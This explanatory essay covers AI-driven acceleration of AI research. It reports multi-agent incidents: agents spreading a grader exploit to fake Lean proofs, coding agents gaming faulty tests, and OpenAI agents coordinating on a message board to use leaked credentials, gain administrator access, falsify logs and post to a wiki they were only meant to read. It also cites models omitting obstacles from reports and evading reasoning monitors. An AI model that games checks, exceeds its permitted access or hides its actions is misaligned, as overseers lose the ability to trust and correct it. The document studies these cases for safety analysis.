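In a 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers told the agents to collaborate and gave them a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library that automatically received every proof the grader accepted. Once the grader accepted an agent's proof, that problem was closed to all the other agents. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

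The agents solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one agent found a gap in the grader's checks that let it earn credit for fake proofs. These went into the library with the real ones, where other agents studied them and copied the trick. Within 27 minutes, the grader had credited the agents with solving all the remaining problems.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the researchers' breakdown of the 100 agents:

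- 9 used the trick despite the rule.
- 5 hesitated at first and then used it.
- 24 refused and objected.
- 62 never noticed it.

Fourteen agents were enough to use up all the remaining problems, so the trick spread to fewer agents than the speed of the collapse suggests. One agent that changed its mind had seen fake proofs accepted without penalty and reasoned that the warning was a bluff. Others saw that honest work was pointless if a cheating agent could close the problem first.

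The objectors warned other agents, filed bug reports and demanded that the organisers reopen the problems. Nobody read the reports during the run, and the agents could not remove a fake proof from the library. The Next Web says that the same behaviour appeared in separate runs.

At OpenAI, by contrast, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted one. The models were different, and the conference provided a channel for complaints, while the OpenAI agents saw no easy way to report anything. Either difference could explain the result.

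### Measuring how a cheat spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of spread in 17 experiments on models with fixed weights, most of them using gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so it could pass every test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted".

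That comparison overstates the effect of seeing the cheat because the teams were also told that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. That instruction alone led 30 of 68 single agents (44%) to cheat. In a separate experiment that held the instructions constant, seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. Not every model showed this effect, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

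Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

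The experiments also suggest why the objectors at the conference failed. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had accepted. At the conference, a fake proof reached the library only after the grader had accepted it, so every warning came too late.

### What survives the end of a run

A model's context is the text it can read while it works, including its instructions and any messages it has read. A new message can change what the model does at the next step, but the effect normally lasts only as long as the context. When Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

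| Where a discovery is held | Which agents can use it | When it takes effect | What removes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent's context | That agent | At once | The end of the run |
| A shared board or library | Any agent that reads it | On reading | Deleting every copy |
| The weights | Every copy of the new model | After training and release | More training, or a return to the old weights |

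The board at OpenAI moved discoveries from the first row to the second. Occasional faults reset an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory, but its messages stayed on the board. METR also saw signs that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. Notes probably worked better here than in Vaid's experiment because the agents wrote them for one another and shared a larger problem. Vaid's second agent had a new problem, so notes on the first one helped it little.

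If a company trained its next model on the records of successful agents, a trick from a message board could reach even copies that never read the board. Such retraining moves a discovery to the third row, as happens with Google's phone keyboard. Vaid calls it an open question whether a cheat that gets into training data would do lasting harm.

Something like this may already have happened at OpenAI. Its technical report on the incident traces the first message board to training runs in May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents could use such boards while OpenAI was training the research agents that built the July board. If finding other agents helped them complete their tasks, training would have reinforced the habit. The timing doesn't prove this, because copies of one model can also have the same idea separately, as they did with the mailboxes.

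This group comes closest of the systems so far to choosing its own direction. Its agents chose their own projects and learned from their own experiments, although people set the aim of passing the test. They passed the shared-learning test within minutes whenever other agents read the board. They also partly passed the reflection test, because a group that learns through messages changes how it learns when it reorganises them. The gains compounded for a few days as agents built on each other's tools. But like hyperagents, the agents could not change the model they ran on, which limited how far they could improve.

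### Stopping a dispersed group

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not determine why. Activity fell sharply, far more than if a single run had been halted, but the remaining agents continued, and by 13 July they had gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

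Blocking one account would not have been enough either, because on 10 July an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems on 13 July by locking the agents out altogether, but the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure continued.

OpenAI had already erased the group's memory when it repaired an earlier break-in. On 6 July it replaced the software store with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages agents had left there. Testing resumed the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were exchanging messages through the new store.

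A weight update would change only the agents started with the new weights. Text on the board would remain, and agents running another model could still read it. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the activity, but GPT-5.6 Sol had also used the board.

Unlike a leaderless network of volunteers, this group could still have been stopped by OpenAI acting on all these parts together, because the company controlled every run and the store that held most of the messages. It was harder to recognise that there was a group to stop. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the messages. The company detected the later activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the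 agents out.

### What monitoring one agent at a time misses

A company that tested Vaid's model alone would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might have thought it fairly safe. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. It also warns that copies may go wrong together, which would defeat any plan that relies on most agents to keep a few bad ones in check. On 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 established agents on OpenAI's board joined the attack. Many had noted that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

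The records of single agents can mislead in other ways. Agents divided the work, so one found the credentials and another later gained deeper access to Hugging Face. A reviewer who read only one record could miss the connection. In at least 96 of the records, about 7%, agents had also falsified entries so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found only small tests of this technique, though larger uses would have been harder to detect.

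Monitoring the channel between agents would have shown much more. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the software store in that period, so a person who read it could have seen the attack take shape. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, suggests giving agents official channels that people can watch. The conference shows that somebody must actually watch these channels and be able to act, since its agents reported the cheating through an official channel while it was still going on.

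Agents may also find other channels. Clark writes that in mid-June, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were only supposed to be able to read the internet, not write to it. They used the posts to pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. A monitor on OpenAI's internal software store would not have caught those messages.

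## How much AI systems now contribute to building their successors

An AI laboratory is the closest existing thing to the hypothetical network of 10,000 machines. Its AI agents write training code and run experiments on large clusters of chips, and the models they help train later take over their work. In ordinary distributed training, the machines only carry out the training procedure, but in a laboratory they also write parts of it. People still choose the problems and decide which results to use. It is not yet clear how much the machines' work has sped up progress, and most of the published figures come from the companies that run the laboratories.

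### What the companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. It also said that Claude, its family of models, had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "led" for work that Claude carries out under human supervision, so the figure does not mean that Claude sets the research direction.

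Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led. Chen and colleagues found that a model's judgement of its own work is among the least reliable kinds of feedback, and the 26% that Claude led may not be the most important part. Even if the ratings are right, the figure does not measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% refers to staff time and Claude now does all of that work instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

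OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet it. These ratings come from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, High meant roughly that a model helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, covered full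 automation of AI research. If OpenAI still uses those definitions, the High rating means that Astra is a very good assistant to researchers.

Assistants are also getting cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost. A laboratory could run more than three times as many agents on similar work for the same money.

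### Why eight times as much code does not mean eight times the progress

Writing code is only one part of a research project. The made-up project below takes ten days, half of them for coding.

| | Before | Coding eight times faster | Coding instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 5 days | 0.6 days | 0 days |
| Choosing the question, waiting for experiments, interpreting results | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
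| Total | 10 days | 5.6 days | 5 days |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.8 times | 2 times |

A researcher who spends half their time coding can at most double the number of projects they complete, however fast the coding gets. If each project still needs the same amount of code, the amount of code can at most double too. Anthropic's has grown eightfold, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong there. Perhaps coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the time, or people have found ways to substitute code for other work. Or perhaps each project now contains at least four times as much code, which could mean more experiments and better tests, or just longer programs. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning to estimate how much more a researcher at Anthropic now gets done, but says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

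Waiting for experiments to run is a particular problem because agents don't shorten the wait by writing more experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips for 100 experiments a week and its agents propose 800, the extra 700 help only if the agents are good at picking the best 100.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual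 does not make the whole company equally faster. The answers could be honest even if the company sped up much less, since a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work, with none on the rest, would only double the overall pace.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are far better, but the trial shows that people can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, such as its own tests of the model.

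### METR's estimate

It is better to measure how fast the models improve, since the extra code is meant to speed that up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with data from inside the company. METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 people. They also saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and records of Anthropic's spending on running agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort for the assessment at about two and a half full-time staff.

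The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. This means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

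The table shows how the result depends on the calculation.

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

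The 1.7 figure comes from the system card of Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, including three recent ones whose training runs finished between July and October. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The evidence for a sustained acceleration therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

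The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 is too high, because underrating the older models makes the later rise look steeper. The second explanation would not cast the same doubt on Anthropic's acceleration.

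The index has weaknesses of its own. It measures well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, which reinforcement learning improves most easily, and many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. A ratio of two growth rates also makes sense only if a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which nobody can verify directly. METR's list of possible errors, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, includes the possibility that Anthropic improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025. But the errors could also go the other way, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

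The doubling METR found went against expectations. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These expectations make it less likely that METR found a doubling because it was looking for one, although its team still disagreed about how to interpret the data.

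### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Models might improve faster because a company buys more chips, hires more people, finds better data or makes a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring or a breakthrough could have started it, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that such causes would not account for how long the acceleration has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it today.

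The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of the research as a whole. If progress went from a speed of 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate in this example.

This part of the assessment is weaker than the measurement of speed. METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other explanations, and it could not compare Anthropic with a similar company that did the same research without AI. Any cause METR overlooked would therefore be counted in AI's share. The estimate is at least consistent with the interviews, in which staff described AI mainly as an assistant that speeds up people's work. It could be right even if agents do no research alone.

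### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

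METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says Anthropic did not want to give competitors "a roadmap". That is a reasonable concern, but the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, especially the 80% figure.

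Two details bear on that trust. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports both details, based on METR's disclosures.

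It is unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. But a finding of rapid acceleration also moves it toward a threshold at which it has promised stricter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development.

### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, defines that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Progress must be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

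In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. thezvi recalls that its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's finding of about 2 in November sounds like a contradiction, but it isn't necessarily one:

- METR's data ran to October and included the newest internal models, which raised the estimate.
- METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI. With a total of 2 and an AI share of 80%, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. For AI alone to double it, the total would have to be 2.25.
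- METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much. If that rate was higher, the same progress is a smaller multiple of it.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also contains all of these figures. The data are too imprecise to distinguish 1.8 from 2.2, but the policy treats these as different situations. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, reads the policy as requiring only that AI is a plausible main cause of an overall doubling, and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

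The conflict over Anthropic's August risk report is clearer. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

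METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low. It adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to trigger precautions before they are urgent, so there is little point in arguing over whether the speed-up is 1.97 or 2.

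### Agents working on whole research questions

The evidence so far concerns people working with AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents can do alone. They gave the agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have found or memorised the answers. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agents tackle the same question as a team of human researchers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. The papers' original authors assessed the work and rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

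Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. Both companies have also released stronger models since then. But the pattern fits what METR heard at Anthropic a few months later. Agents could do the programming, which is easy to check, but could not yet turn a question into research that experts would accept. A company that counted only code or completed experiments would have recorded both cases as successes.

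### What people still do

Bot Mutiny summarises METR's finding that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions could come soon. For now, people at both companies choose the research priorities and decide which of the agents' results are sound enough to use.

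Checking results may get harder as models improve. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, reports that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If an agent reports that a new training method works but leaves out that two of five runs failed, a supervisor who reads only the report may adopt a bad method. Reading the logs could prevent this, but it would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

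People also have less time to check each generation. Two of Anthropic's three recent training runs took place mostly during METR's eleven-week assessment.

Of the four tests, a laboratory's machines do best on compounding. The Indian Express reports METR's view that AI's contribution to the acceleration has grown over time, as one would expect if each model helps to build one that is better at helping. Neither the training experiments nor the groups of agents compounded on this scale. It remains uncertain whether the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its assessment several times and was not confident in it.

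Agents share discoveries quickly through their company's code, but the weights change only with the next model, a month or two later. Like INTELLECT-2, the machines pass the own-signal test only in part, because people choose the problems. They come closer to passing the reflection test than DiLoCo did, since agents now write code that determines how their successors learn, but they still don't pass because people decide which changes to make. The companies' published figures do not show how often staff reject or alter what the agents propose.

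## Mathematical models of how fast self-improvement could go

A laboratory that has doubled its speed may keep accelerating or settle at the new pace. Which happens depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and on how much harder the next one has become. Several models of these two effects give similar conditions for runaway improvement, but nobody has good measurements of the numbers that go into them.

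### Two limits on any speed-up

The limit on gains from faster coding also applies to research as a whole. If AI does 90% of a 100-day project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project takes 10 days, so research goes at most 10 times as fast. Automating 99% would raise the limit to 100 times.

Output also grows more slowly than the number of copies of an AI researcher, because some copies repeat work that others have done or wait for others' results. If output grows as the square root of the number of copies, for example, 10,000 copies produce 100 times as much as one copy, and doubling the output takes four times as many copies.

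The two limits reinforce each other. On these assumptions, 100 machines would cut the 90 days of automated work to 9, so the project would take 19 days. With 10,000 machines it would take 10.9 days, so the extra 9,900 would save only about eight days.

These limits apply to AI of a fixed ability. A better model might take over some of the remaining 10% or waste less effort on duplicate work. Whether improvement compounds depends on what happens over many rounds.

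### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reduces the question to one number, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

- a is the recursive gain, or how much one more unit of AI research ability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit were lost.
- χ is the closure of the loop, the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model.
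- σ is the hardening of the frontier, or how much productivity each unit of progress costs because the easier ideas have gone.

If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later cycles. If R is below 1, its effect fades.

R does not measure how fast a laboratory is progressing now. In the made-up example below, laboratory A has far more chips and staff than laboratory B, but works in a field where ideas are running out faster. The figures leave out the delay between an improvement and its benefits.

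| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting speed | 10 units a year | 1 unit a year |
| Productivity gained per unit of progress (χa) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Productivity lost per unit of progress (σ) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Time to advance 10 units | 16 months | Nearly 8 years |
| Speed after 10 units | 6.1 units a year | 1.6 units a year |

Laboratory A improves much faster than B, but its progress is self-limiting. B's progress is self-amplifying, but so slow that an observer would see nothing unusual for years. More chips or staff would speed up both laboratories without changing R, because they would speed up the gains and the hardening equally. In Burtsev's basic model, a steep line on a benchmark chart is therefore not enough to show that improvement is self-amplifying.

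### How long each cycle takes

An improvement helps later research only after the laboratory has built it into a new model and put that model to work. Burtsev calls this delay τ. Suppose a discovery puts a laboratory one unit ahead of where it would have been. At best, the lead is R units after one cycle and R² after two, so it grows at a rate of:

ln(R) / τ

With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the rate is 0.81 a year and the lead doubles in about ten months. This is the shortest possible doubling time, and a laboratory approaches it only when its research is very fast. If the laboratory advanced at a pace that, without feedback, would cut its productivity by 63% a year, the lead would take about 28 months to double. Buying more chips would bring the doubling time closer to ten months but never below it, while a three-month cycle would lower the limit to five months.

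The cycle may already be shorter than six months. Anthropic finished three internal training runs between July and October. If the whole cycle took two months, a lead could double in three and a half months.

A network that improves its scaffold could complete each round of self-improvement much faster still, but speed alone would not keep it improving. Hyperagents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, as we would expect if R had fallen below 1.

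The delay also matters for the most extreme forecasts. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle takes has to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first cycle took six months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many cycles would fit into a year. But the tenth would have to finish in under nine hours and the twentieth in under 40 seconds, and a training run can't be that short. The paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow any real growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity, though they say nobody knows where the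 slowdown would come.

### Two laboratories that amplify each other

Burtsev's result for groups is the most relevant to a network. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each unit of improvement in one produces 0.7 units of further improvement there. On its own, each laboratory has an R of 0.7, so its improvements fade. But each unit also produces 0.4 units of improvement in the other laboratory, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The table tracks one unit of improvement that starts in laboratory A, treating each development cycle as a single step.

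| Cycle | A without B | A with B | B | A and B together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

The total grows by a factor of 1.1 in every cycle, because each unit of gain at one laboratory produces 0.7 units there and 0.4 at the other. The pair amplifies gains although neither laboratory does alone. This growth is slow but doesn't fade. With six-month cycles, the total would take at least three and a half years to double. If the transfer fell below 0.3, the joint factor would drop below 1 and the pair would become self-limiting.

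For laboratories of different sizes, the joint factor is the largest eigenvalue of a table of what each one passes to itself and to every other. For identical members, it is the sum of what one member passes to itself and to all the others. For example, ten thousand machines that each return 0.00011 of a gain to every machine, including themselves, have a joint factor of 1.1. An engineer who tested one of these machines alone would find almost no self-improvement.

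The sum grows with the size of the network only if new machines contribute something that the others lack. If they mostly repeat one another's experiments, each machine passes on less as the network grows, which is the parallel-effort limit again. The result also counts only improvements to research ability. A group of agents that shares answers quickly, as the agents at OpenAI did, may still have a low joint factor if the answers don't make the agents better at research.

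Secrecy between companies lowers the transfer but does not necessarily prevent amplification. Burtsev simulated three closed laboratories, the strongest with an R of exactly 1, and three open ones that each had an R below 1 but shared a lot. The open group put in 20% less effort and had longer cycles, but it still went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group.

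### What Burtsev's scenarios assume

R may not stay above 1. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a ceiling and that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows without limit as AI approaches it, so R eventually falls towards zero. A new paradigm could raise the ceiling and start another round of amplification.

He places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence at 80%. Without feedback, human-level AI would arrive in 2050, a date he takes from surveys of experts. The scenarios differ only in the strength of the recursive gain. The second column shows the peak value of R that follows from his formula.

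| Scenario | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters even if R never gets near 1. In the smooth scenario, it brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Crossing 1 doesn't necessarily make take-off sudden, since take-off lasts about 12 years if R peaks at 1.06. A take-off of months needs an R several times the threshold.

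The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Burtsev says that existing evidence is not enough to determine the recursive gain, the closure or the hardening, so he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour. The model also treats research ability as a single quantity, although current agents program well but choose research questions badly. The formula for R describes small changes around a steady course, and he proves the network result only for gains that travel without delay. The threshold seems more reliable than the dates, because a group of economists reached a very similar one using a different approach.

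### The economists' threshold

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of staff and chips stayed the same. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike Burtsev, they try to put real numbers into the condition, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's assessment of Anthropic also relied on a company version of this index.

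1. In recent years, research effort and the efficiency of training algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. So 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. Across past models, 1% more efficiency is worth about 0.065 points on the index.
3. About 15% more research effort is therefore worth one extra point.
4. The loop sustains itself if one extra point of ability makes research at least 15% more productive.

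To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the older model gave engineers no clear benefit. For recent models, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. In Burtsev's terms, R would be about 0.6.

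Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be lower than 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and the benefit per point has probably been rising, so the latest point could be worth more than 15%.

The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that algorithms now become ten times more efficient each year when all of development is counted, not just pre-training. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year, with efficiency still tripling, the threshold rises to about 23%.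 In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

An acceleration could also be narrow, if the loop continues in work that a program can check while progress elsewhere stays ordinary. Or it could be brief, because some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, if training code already runs at half its maximum speed, even a much more intelligent system can at most double that speed.

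The calculation leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which buys more chips, and the chips help train better models. An AI company's progress could therefore accelerate for years even if its research loop were too weak to sustain itself, as long as customers and investors kept paying.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) estimates, based on Cunningham and colleagues' model, that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' own figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

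Most of that gap could come from how much AI actually helps researchers. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each point on the index adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over the same 16 points, that would multiply productivity by about 1.3 to 1.6 instead of four. This is quite possible, since technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the gain in research is probably smaller.

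Naam's other arguments, as summarised in the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, are that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each increase in ability brings a smaller speed-up, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly argue that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. In September, Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. That argument has held up least well, because METR has since found acceleration at Anthropic. METR's finding doesn't refute the argument about rising costs, because a company can speed up while paying more for every step.

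He allows that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Whether chips for experiments are the bottleneck

Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether the method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no more chips, progress would depend on how well thinking could replace experiments.

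Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is low if two inputs are needed together, like drivers and taxis, and high if one can replace the other. The table shows how much research output would grow if research labour rose and the number of chips stayed the same. The figures come from a standard formula that gives labour and chips equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
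| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times the output | 2 times the output |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

If the elasticity is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by 10,000 achieves little more than multiplying it by 100, and an explosion based on software alone is impossible. It is hard to see what would prevent such an explosion if the elasticity is 2.

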